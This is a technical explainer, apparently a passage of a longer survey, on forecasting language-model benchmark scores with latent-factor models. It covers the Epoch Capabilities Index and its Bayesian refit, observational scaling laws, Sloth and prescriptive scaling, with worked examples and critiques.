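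The corrected average from the extrapolation test uses the same formula, with a regression instead of a low-rank model. This is why its error on stronger models was 4.0 points, compared with 14.9 for low-rank completion. The correction requires running the model on a random sample of the target benchmark. A control variate can therefore make a partial test more precise, but it cannot correct BenchPress's prediction for a benchmark the model has never been run on.

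### What the theoretical guarantees assume

Karuturi and colleagues offer guarantees for tasks that a model has never taken, but these assume that every score follows the same r-factor formula, plus noise without heavy tails. The width of their prediction intervals is proportional to the noise and inversely proportional to the smallest singular value of the selected benchmarks' loadings. This singular value measures how well the benchmarks determine the factor, or combination of factors, they capture least.

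In the earlier example, the code and mathematics benchmarks have loadings of 0.8 on general ability and ±0.5 on a lean towards code. With one benchmark of each kind, the smallest singular value of the loading matrix is 0.71. With two code benchmarks it is zero, because general ability cannot be distinguished from the lean using their scores alone. The guaranteed interval is then infinitely wide, however precise the two scores are.

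Public score tables violate the assumptions of latent-factor models in several ways. Most seriously, a new task may require an ability that no existing benchmark measures, so its score is not a combination of the same r factors. The noise is also unlikely to be small and unbiased, since developers may report optimistic scores and different harnesses can produce very different results. Percentages need a transformation such as the logit before a sum of products can fit them well.

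Karuturi and colleagues describe their interval as an "oracle" guarantee, which normally means that it assumes the loadings are known. But anyone using the BenchPress table has to estimate the loadings from scores that are not a random sample, sometimes from as few as eight.

In their own test, Karuturi and colleagues found that the share of 95% intervals containing the true score was within 0.8 percentage points of 95%. This is encouraging for similar tasks, but all 86 tasks came from six benchmark suites, so the test provides little evidence about how well the intervals would work for a task unlike any of them.

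A valid interval for a score does not guarantee how a model will behave in every case. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski) works out when random tests can certify a model's performance across several environments. Testing a system's outputs cannot in general guarantee that it will always follow a rule, even if the system is as simple as a logic circuit of limited size. A safety score of 99%, whether predicted or measured, therefore cannot show that a model will never give a dangerous answer.

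## One-factor logistic models and the Epoch Capabilities Index

When a model has no scores, a latent-factor baseline predicts only each benchmark's average, but next year's best models will probably be stronger than this year's. The simplest fix is to give every model a single capability number, extend the trend in those numbers to a future date, and convert the result back into benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, develops such a scale, and Epoch AI now maintains a version of it as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

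### One capability number per model

The model has one equation:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(slope of b × (capability of m − difficulty of b)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which reverses the logit. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale:

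| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at a capability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at a capability of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Taking the logit of both sides removes the logistic function:

logit of the expected score = slope × capability − slope × difficulty.

The first term is a factor times a loading. The second term is the same for every AI model, so it is a benchmark level. The equation is therefore a one-factor model on the logit scale, with no separate offset for each AI model. It describes each AI model with one number, while BenchPress uses three.

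BenchPress fits logits, while the paper's method minimises squared errors in the scores themselves, plus a small penalty, so scores near the ceiling have little influence on its fit. The researchers estimated 253 parameters from 1,324 scores, which covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

The equation comes from the two-parameter model in item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had taken different exams. That model gives the probability that a student answers a question correctly, with the student's ability in place of capability and the question's "discrimination" in place of the slope. The paper applies the same curve to whole benchmarks because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

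A logistic curve may fit whole benchmarks less well than it fits single questions. If half of a benchmark's questions are easy and the other half are extremely hard, scores will stay near 50% for a while as models improve, but a logistic curve is steepest at 50%. The fit also depends on what counts as one benchmark. The researchers point out that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark in two would double its weight.

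The researchers tested the model by ten-fold cross-validation, which hides a tenth of the scores at a time. The mean squared error was 0.0098, or a root mean squared error of about 10 points. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so this error is not comparable with BenchPress's median error.

A single number cannot represent a model's specialities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than the fit predicts on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models score lower than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Epoch AI's principal component analysis found a similar pattern in its second component. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra overall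 but three points ahead in software.

### Linking models that share no benchmark

Suppose three models have these scores, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | ? |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | ? | 50% |

A and C have no benchmark in common, but we can compare them through B, which has scores on both benchmarks. If we set the difficulty of Benchmark 1 to 0, A's capability is also 0, because A scored 50% on it. B's 88% has a logit of 2, so B's capability is 2. B's 12% on Benchmark 2 has a logit of −2, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4. C scored 50% there, so C's capability is also 4. The model then predicts that A would score about 2% on Benchmark 2 and that C would score about 98% on Benchmark 1.

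This comparison depends entirely on B. If B's score on Benchmark 2 had been 27% instead of 12%, the benchmark's difficulty and C's capability would both have been 3. Real slopes are also unknown, and estimating them requires several models on each benchmark. The paper therefore excludes models with three or fewer scores. The same linking works with private tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic used its own version to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, combining internal and external benchmarks.

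Setting Benchmark 1's difficulty to 0 was arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the differences between them, so every predicted score would stay the same. As in other factor models, doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes would not change the predictions either. The scores therefore cannot determine the scale's zero point or its unit.

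The paper fixes the scale's zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

### Why saturated benchmarks say little about strong models

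Near the top of a logistic curve, where scores bunch together, a little noise in the score translates into a lot of uncertainty about capability:

uncertainty in capability ≈ noise in the score / (slope × p × (1 − p)),

where p is the expected score. The product p × (1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.0475 at 95%. With the same noise, a score of 95% therefore leaves about five times as much uncertainty.

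*A benchmark is a sensor* (2026) applies this calculation to the private questions in Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A score of 50% would imply an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% would imply 176 ± 4. These ranges assume constant noise. According to the post, scores actually vary less near the ends of the curve, so the real increase in uncertainty is probably smaller.

Very hard benchmarks have the opposite problem. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores show that the benchmark is hard but not how hard. The researchers think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A forecast based on those estimates would predict that models solve these benchmarks later than they actually will.

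### Extending capability to a future date

The estimates of capability use no information about release dates, which enter only in a second stage:

1. Estimate the capability of every model from the score table.
2. Keep the models that had the highest capability at the time of their release.
3. Fit a straight line to their capabilities by release date, and extend it.
4. Use a benchmark's slope and difficulty to convert the forecast capability into an expected score.

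The paper carries out the first three steps and suggests the fourth as a possible use. On data from 2023 onwards, it finds that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The result does not depend heavily on any particular benchmark. The researchers re-estimated the slope 100 times, randomly dropping some benchmarks each time, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

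How much a gain in ECI raises a score depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's more recent estimate of the trend is 14 ECI points a year. At that rate, if the best model scores 20% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, the best model a year later should score about 83%. With WeirdML's slope, it would score only 43%.

Such a forecast applies to the best model available on a given date. It cannot distinguish a large model from a small one released on the same day, because that requires information such as training compute. It also ignores specialities, so the researchers advise checking that a benchmark does not depend heavily on them, and suggest that extrapolating from the benchmark's own scores may sometimes work better.

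The extrapolation gives a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. Including models from before 2023 lowers the slope to 0.42 units a year and the forecast to about 3.8. This is below the 4.0 obtained by applying the bottom of the slope's original confidence interval to GPT-5's score, so that interval understates the forecast's uncertainty. It accounts for errors in the slope, but not for the choice of period or the possibility that the trend will change.

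The researchers also checked how the method would have performed in September 2024, and found that it would have slightly underestimated the frontier over the following year. They chose this date as a hard case because OpenAI was just introducing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single test over one year, and the test compared forecast capabilities with later capability estimates rather than with benchmark scores.

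### Detecting an acceleration

A common scale can also show whether progress is speeding up, which is hard to see on individual benchmarks because they saturate. The researchers fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, estimate the breakpoint from the data, and compare the slopes. They flag an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeds a threshold.

To test this procedure, the researchers simulated score tables in which capabilities suddenly began to rise faster. With moderate noise, the procedure detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months if the doubling affected all models. But it also flagged an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none, and this figure ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If there is a 20% chance that progress has really accelerated, and the procedure never misses a real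 case, a flag would raise the probability only to about 40%. They recommend treating a flag as a reason to look for other evidence.

In the real data, the best breakpoint was April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar acceleration, of 90%, in the ECI at the same date. It compares this with a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people.

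The two measures are not fully independent evidence. Developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning around this time. If they trained on the kinds of task that both measures use, both would rise faster even without faster progress on other kinds of task.

### The Bayesian fit

In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI changed the ECI to a Bayesian method. It keeps the same logistic curve but draws many plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, as Bayesian matrix factorisation does with factors and loadings. A model's ECI is its average capability across these sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

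The method starts with wide, flat priors for capability and difficulty, which means that it favours no particular value before seeing the scores. It learns from the data how much slopes and noise typically vary between benchmarks, which helps when a benchmark has few scores. Each benchmark has its own noise level, and the noise shrinks near 0% and 100%:

standard deviation of a score = 2 × (noise at 50%) × √(p × (1 − p)).

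At a score of 95%, the noise is 44% of its level at a score of 50%. The capability estimate is then 2.3 times as uncertain at 95% as at 50%, compared with about five times under constant noise.

Epoch AI rescales every set of values so that the two anchor models stay at 130 and 150, so their scores have no uncertainty. The interval for any other model describes its position relative to these anchors.

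The new method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another, calculated as the share of plausible sets in which the first model has the higher value. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put this probability at 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1. Switching methods changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

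These probabilities assume that one number describes each model and that the model's deviations from its predicted scores are independent across benchmarks. But a model that is unusually good at code will probably beat its predicted scores on several coding benchmarks at once. The method counts these results as separate pieces of evidence for high general capability, so its intervals may be too narrow for specialised models.

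### How to record a perfect score

The Bayesian method treats scores as draws from a beta distribution, which covers only values strictly between 0% and 100%, so Epoch AI clips perfect scores to 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that this choice affects the results.

The reason is that the formula for the beta distribution includes the logarithm of 1 minus the score, which is −6.9 for a score of 99.9% and −4.6 for 99%. Recording a perfect score as 99.9% instead of 99% therefore makes it stronger evidence of high capability, even though the model gave the same answers.

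Suppose a model's only score is 100%, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 and a noise level of 10 points at 50%. The expected score that fits best is 98.8% if we record the score as 99.9%, and 97.4% if we record it as 99%. The two estimates of the model's capability differ by about 4 ECI points.

The effect is smaller when a model also has mid-range scores. Strong models tend to have the most perfect scores and the fewest mid-range ones, so the effect is probably largest for frontier models. It should have been much smaller under the paper's least-squares fit, where the two ways of recording the score differ by only 0.9 percentage points on a nearly flat part of the curve.

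### Readings up to November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record with an ECI of 174. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, and the new score is above the trend for reasoning models before Astra.

Epoch AI puts that trend at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. We can estimate the size of the jump by extending a line with this slope from four early record-holders:

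| Model | Release date | ECI | Value of the line on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 167 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 167 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 169 |

Fable 5.2 is 5 to 7 points above these values, or about four to six months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI may be speeding up AI research, but caution that Fable 5.2 is only one data point.

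Frontier models' scores also change after release, because Epoch AI refits the whole table when new results arrive. Lee reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, and Astra had reached 169 by 11 November. These changes of two and three points are not negligible compared with a lead of five points.

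Saturation adds to the uncertainty. A model with an ECI of 174 would score about 93% on the private Tier 4 questions, based on the curve from *A benchmark is a sensor*. Even one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks therefore gives limited information about how far above 170 a model's ECI is.

### The dispute over the unit

Critics object that the ECI scale has no natural unit, so a straight line on it may not represent steady progress. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also describes absolute values as meaningless by themselves.

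Suppose the best model's ECI rises by 10 points a year. We could replace the ECI with another scale that doubles every five points, and redraw the benchmark curves to match:

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Alternative scale | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Score on a benchmark with difficulty 150 and slope 0.2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |

Progress is steady on the first scale and explosive on the second, yet both give exactly the same scores. The second scale is plausible too. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady growth in the ECI meant exponential growth in the length of the tasks that models could complete.

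The logistic curve implies that, on any given benchmark, equal gains in capability multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same amount. This property could determine the unit of capability, but the data provide little support for this particular curve. The researchers also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it did slightly better in cross-validation (mean squared error of 0.0095 against 0.0098). The two curves imply very different distances between scores. Going from 90% to 99% requires a slightly larger gain in capability than going from 50% to 90% on the logistic curve, but less than a quarter as much on the straight line.

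Claims about the relative size of two advances depend on this choice. In the paper's fit to the longer period, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1 unit, compared with about 0.6 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the later step less impressive. The researchers suggest that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, and that sparse data make the estimate for GPT-3 unreliable. The scale may also stretch recent progress, and the scores alone cannot rule this out.

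A stronger reply is that score forecasts can be checked whichever capability scale they come from. Epoch AI publishes the actual scores and the curve that converts an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark. In the example above, someone who knew only the first two years could extend a straight line on either scale. The ECI line reaches 160 in year 2, which implies a score of 88%. The line on the alternative scale goes from 1 to 4 to 7, and 7 is equivalent to an ECI of 154, which implies a score of 69%. The actual score in year 2 would show which line forecast better.

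The choice of unit is therefore part of the forecast and can be tested against later scores. Such a test could justify using a straight line to predict scores, but it would not show that equal gains on the scale are equally important. It also requires scores from models released after the forecast, because Epoch AI fitted its curves to the scores it plots beside them.

Existing data may not be enough to determine the shape of a trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* applies a Bayesian item response model to METR's tasks and finds that four shapes of growth fit equally well, though their forecasts differ by years. The 95% interval for the date when the time horizon reaches 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 with a linear trend, and July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic one.

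Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training, does have a natural unit, the bit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and discussed it alongside ECI trends. But Kaplan notes that this loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, so it would miss improvements from that stage, including much of what distinguishes reasoning models.

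A high ECI also does not show how well a model does a particular job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a test of six models on real tasks from its own work. None of the six, including the index's top two models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

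## Forecasting models that add compute, size and model family

A developer choosing between a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and one with 70 billion needs to forecast the scores of both before training either. Unlike a release-date trend, a structured model can distinguish the two because it links scores to information available before training, such as parameter count, the amount of training text and the results of earlier models from the same family.

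Researchers count training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs), is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs.

Adding compute to a factor model can also give forecasters a reason to trust an extrapolation, because the model then has a curve relating scores to compute. If scores have followed a smooth curve while compute grew a thousandfold, that curve may well hold for the next tenfold increase.

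The main drawback is that the formula requires inputs that developers of closed models rarely disclose. Ruan and colleagues' data have no compute figures for GPT-4 and Claude 2, or for Mistral 7B, an open model whose token count is missing. The formula also covers only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. Ruan and colleagues ignored the data used for later instruction tuning because it was typically a small fraction of the total. Leaving out later training is harder to justify for reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning after pretraining.

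### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that links performance to resources such as compute. The usual way to find one is to train the same kind of model at several sizes, which few researchers can afford. Ruan and colleagues instead pooled existing models from many families. Their observational scaling law has three parts:

1. score on a standard benchmark ≈ sum of (loading × factor)
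2. factor ≈ family's slope × log(compute) + family's intercept
3. score on a harder task ≈ h × σ(weighted sum of factors + constant)

σ is the logistic function and h is a scale factor between 0.8 and 1, which was 1 in most tests. Only the second part depends on the family. The law therefore assumes that two models with the same factor values will do equally well on the harder task, even if one family needed ten times as much compute to reach those values.

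The researchers derived the factors by applying PCA to the scores of 77 base models (those without instruction tuning) on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, the coding test HumanEval and the school arithmetic test GSM8K. The models belong to 21 families. Fewer than 1% of the scores were missing, and the researchers filled these in by applying PCA repeatedly. They used percentage scores without a logit transformation and kept three components.

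For the second part, they plotted the first component against the logarithm of compute in twelve families. A straight line fitted well in every family, with an R-squared of at least 0.94, but the slopes that Ruan and colleagues found varied widely:

| Family | Gain in the first component from ten times the compute | Value at 10²³ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| Llama 2 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
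| Qwen1.5 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Falcon | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | −0.13 |
| OPT | 0.13 | −0.15 |

The high R-squared values are weaker evidence than they seem. Llama 2 has only three models, and a line with two free parameters will pass close to almost any three points that rise steadily.

Some of the variation in slopes probably comes from measuring scores as percentages. OPT models of nearly every size score about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing, and a component computed from percentages cannot rise much until models score above chance. But the families also differ in efficiency. The largest BLOOM model used more than four times as much compute as Llama 2 7B, yet it scored 31% on MMLU, compared with 44% for Llama 2 7B.

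The lines also put models from different families on a common scale. Ruan and colleagues estimate how much compute Llama 2 would have needed to match a given model. For simplicity, this example uses only the first component, on which the largest OPT model has a value of −0.17. The Llama 2 line reaches this value at about 2.8 × 10²² FLOPs, or 40% of the compute that OPT used.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

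Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones:

| Target | Models used for fitting | Models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words; questions in Persian | 47 with up to 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs | 30 with more compute |
| Three-digit subtraction; two-digit multiplication | Those with up to 2.1 × 10²² FLOPs | Those with more compute |
| GSM8K with and without step-by-step reasoning | 47 with up to 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs | 30 with more compute |
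| AgentBench and AgentBoard, two sets of agent tasks | The lower-scoring 90% | The top 10% |

The first four tasks were expected to be hard to forecast because earlier work had described models as suddenly gaining the ability to do them at a certain size. With more models plotted, Ruan and colleagues found smooth S-shaped curves. Three factors predicted the larger models' performance with a lower mean squared error than training compute did, and model size did worse than compute. For the arithmetic tasks and GSM8K, they left GSM8K out of the benchmarks used to compute the factors, since including it would have made the prediction too easy.

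Splitting models by compute does not cleanly separate weak models from strong ones. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model trained partly on synthetic text, scored 58% on MMLU and was in the fitting group, while the largest BLOOM model scored 31% and was in the test group. The researchers therefore also split the models by accuracy on the target task. They tried both kinds of split on each of the four tasks, varying the share of models in the test group from 60% to 5%. Over this range, predictions from three factors had a much lower overall error than predictions from compute or size in seven of the eight combinations of split and task.

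Compute was a poor predictor in some cases, but it gave reasonable forecasts on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It failed to predict the unusually strong results of the Phi models. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging over BBH's many tasks removes some of the noise.

They chose three components partly because that number predicted best in most of their experiments, which makes the reported results slightly optimistic. A preregistered test avoids this problem. They published their fitted formulas in May 2024, and by September they had collected 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas forecast these models' scores reasonably well and again did better than compute-based forecasts, though the predictions for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off.

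The agent results are much weaker evidence. The law closely predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard, using only models that scored at least 10 points lower. But these are very few predictions, and there was no baseline because the closed models' compute is unpublished. HumanEval had a large weight in the fits for both benchmarks, so a regression on HumanEval alone would have been a useful comparison.

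In all these tests, the predictions used only the first and third parts of the law. Ruan and colleagues calculated each target model's factors from its own benchmark scores, so the model had to exist already and have scores on the standard benchmarks. They used compute to choose the test group and as the unit in the plots, but not to make the predictions. Forecasting an untrained model's scores would require the second part of the law, which needs at least two earlier models from the same family to fit its line.

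A latent-factor model, which takes factors from a score table and uses them to predict another column, outperformed the baselines of training compute and model size. The tests therefore support latent factors over compute, but they do not show that adding compute to the factors improves predictions.

### Sloth

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, address the case that these tests leave out, in which a developer has trained a small model and wants to know how a larger one would score. The name is a loose abbreviation of "skills scaling laws". Its formula for the score of a model on a benchmark is

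score = floor + (1 − floor) × σ(sum of (loading × skill) + benchmark constant),

where the floor is the score from guessing. The skills are latent factors, but Sloth calculates them from the model's size and training data:

skill = family efficiency + a × log(parameters) + b × log(tokens) + c × log(parameters) × log(tokens).

Each skill has its own a, b and c, which are the same for every family. Only the efficiency differs between families, and one model is enough to estimate it. If a equals b and c is zero, size and tokens matter only through total compute. The last term lets extra parameters help more when there is more training data. Maia Polo and colleagues added it after noticing that scores rose faster with size in Qwen2 than in Pythia, which had much less training data.

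Suppose models differ in one skill, which rises by 0.5 when the number of parameters grows tenfold. A family's 8-billion-parameter model has expected scores of 60% and 40% on two benchmarks where guessing doesn't help, with loadings of 2 and 1. The family's 70-billion-parameter model, trained on the same number of tokens, has 8.75 times as many parameters, so its skill is 0.47 higher. This adds 0.94 to the first logit and 0.47 to the second, which gives predictions of 79% and 52% without using any scores from the larger model.

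Sharing the skills across benchmarks also reduces the number of parameters to estimate. With 12 benchmarks, 30 families and three skills, the basic version of Sloth has 159 parameters. Fitting a separate compute curve to each benchmark, with its own level for each family, would require 396 in total.

### What the data can identify

Maia Polo and colleagues prove how far Sloth's predictions determine its parameters. Their theorem assumes a fixed logistic curve, fixed floors and standardised skills. It also assumes that no skill's loadings are a combination of the other skills' loadings, and that no input can be calculated from the others. Under these conditions, two sets of parameters that give identical predictions must have the same benchmark constants, and their skills can differ only by an invertible linear transformation. If the skills are uncorrelated, that transformation must be a rotation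 or reflection, as in ordinary factor analysis. So even with compute as an input, we cannot determine from the predictions which skills are the real ones.

If all the models within each family were trained on the same number of tokens, the family efficiencies would absorb the direct effect of tokens, and b could not be estimated. This is the case for Llama 2 and Pythia, so the estimate of b has to come from families such as Falcon and Qwen1.5, whose models differ in both size and tokens.

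The version of Sloth that predicts best replaces the logistic function with a small neural network for each benchmark, and the theorem does not cover it. The network can learn any curve that rises with skill, which helps when scores level off early. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that it may extrapolate badly to a model very different from those used to fit it.

They rotated the three skills in the basic version to make the loadings easier to read, and named them reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mostly on model size, while knowledge depended strongly on both size and tokens. Instruction tuning greatly increased instruction following. However, this skill merged with others when the model had only two skills, and its interpretation also no longer held with four.

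The fitted skills also imply implausible training choices. For a budget of 3.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the fit predicts the highest reasoning skill from a 31-billion-parameter model trained on 0.18 trillion tokens, and the highest knowledge skill from a 0.37-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. These token counts are the lowest and highest that the researchers allowed, based on the range of their data. At all six budgets they tried, the optimum for each skill was at one of the limits they had set. The fit may predict scores well for typical combinations of size and tokens, but it gives little reliable guidance about unusual ones.

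### How well Sloth predicts larger models in a family

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth by holding out all but the smallest model in one family at a time and predicting the larger models' scores. They used the 12 benchmarks from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They treated base and instruction-tuned models as separate families and removed the test family's counterpart from the fit.

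Here are mean absolute errors in percentage points for three of the families, averaged over the first leaderboard's six benchmarks:

| Method | Falcon | Gemma | Yi 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, with the same curve for every family | 9.1 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| Compute, with a separate level for each family | 9.1 | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| Three principal components predicted from compute | 11.2 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
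| Size and tokens, without shared skills | 6.2 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Sloth with three skills | 6.8 | 6.6 | 1.7 |

Sloth predicts better than all three compute-based methods on these families, but the version without shared skills is about as accurate. The results across all families are similar, with Sloth's average error close to or below that of the version without shared skills. Most of Sloth's advantage over the compute-based methods therefore seems to come from separating model size from training tokens and learning the shape of the curve. Sharing skills lets Sloth reach this accuracy with fewer parameters.

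Sloth is not always the most accurate method. On Llama 3, Sloth with three skills had an error of 4.6 points, compared with 2.9 for the compute curve with a separate level for each family. *Skilling laws*, an earlier workshop version by Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, reported better results for larger models such as Llama 3 70B, with an average error of no more than 3.5 points over both leaderboards.

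The third row of the table is a factor model fitted to the same scores. It runs PCA on the scores, predicts each component from compute with a separate intercept for each model family, and converts the components back to scores. It is not a very strong baseline because it is linear and uses untransformed percentages. Maia Polo and colleagues observed that its predictions were often too flat and underestimated the scores of larger models. A version on the logit scale might have reduced Sloth's advantage.

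In a second test, the two smallest models of each family were available, so a separate slope could be fitted for each family. This can make predictions worse. The compute curve's error was 20.3 points on Falcon and 6.5 on Yi 1.5, compared with 9.1 and 2.3 in the first test. The targets were harder because only the larger models remained, but the method with shared slopes for size and tokens had errors of just 7.2 and 1.8. Extending a line from two small models to a much larger model magnifies any noise in the small models' scores.

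Both tests measure how well Sloth transfers to a new family. They do not show whether it could forecast the scores of models stronger than any yet released, because the fit included large models from other families, some newer than the test family.

Maia Polo and colleagues also compared Sloth with the PCA method of Ruan and colleagues in a case where the target models' benchmark scores were known. They extracted three skills with each method, then predicted how Llama 3 70B would do on HumanEval and on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. The errors were similar, although PCA used only the scores and Sloth also used model size, training tokens and family. The extra information therefore brought no clear benefit, but the comparison covers only the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model, which is too few to show whether it helps in general.

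### Prescriptive scaling

A developer may also want to know how well a model could do with good training after the pretraining stage. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate the score that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute do not exceed. Their boundary for each benchmark is a logistic curve,

boundary = lowest level + height × σ(a + b × log(compute)), with b ≥ 0.

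The boundary is fit with a pinball loss, which is asymmetric. A model 10 points above the boundary adds 9.8 to the loss, while one 10 points below adds 0.2. The loss is therefore smallest when about 2% of models are above the boundary.

They chose this over the highest score because a single model can be misleading. One version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BBH, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36%. The highest score also tends to rise as people release more models, even if training methods stay the same.

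Zhang and colleagues divided the second Open LLM Leaderboard into four periods, ending in March 2025. They fitted boundaries to each of the first three periods and tested them on the next one. The table gives averages over six benchmarks and three pairs of periods. Coverage error is the gap between the intended 98% and the actual share of models at or below the boundary, in percentage points:

| Boundary | Coverage error | Pinball loss × 1,000 |
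|---|---|---|
| Same score at every level of compute | 3.6 | 6.23 |
| Separate score for each range of compute | 2.8 | 5.00 |
| Flexible rising curve | 2.4 | 4.92 |
| Logistic curve | 2.2 | 4.93 |

Adding compute as a predictor reduces the pinball loss by about a fifth, but the shape of the curve makes little difference. The test covers only levels of compute found in both periods, so it measures stability over time, not extrapolation to larger training runs.

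On four benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the story-based reasoning test MuSR), the coverage error stayed within 2 points, which is a fairly loose standard. With 500 models, ten should score above a boundary at the 98th percentile, and an error of −2 points means that twenty do. A useless boundary of 100% on every benchmark would also pass, because no model could exceed it and its error would be exactly +2 points. The pinball loss is more informative here because it penalises boundaries that are too high, and it was also stable on these four benchmarks.

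The boundary was less stable for IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and least stable for the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. More of the later models scored above the predicted boundary than it was meant to allow, especially between the first two periods.

Zhang and colleagues then tested about 2,400 open models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were not on the leaderboard. Nearly all the new scores fell below the old boundaries, except on MATH, where models with a lot of compute exceeded them. The leaderboard fit had estimated an attainable MATH score of 54% at 10²⁴ FLOPs. A separate fit by model size and release date, which included the newer models, estimated that the attainable MATH score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the period to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, the same fit estimated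 that it rose from 15% to 52%.

One reason for the difference is that some benchmarks depend more on training after pretraining. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. Much of a mathematics score therefore depends on factors other than pretraining compute. Among the leading models with known compute, GPQA Diamond scores rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH and a mock AIME competition showed no such pattern.

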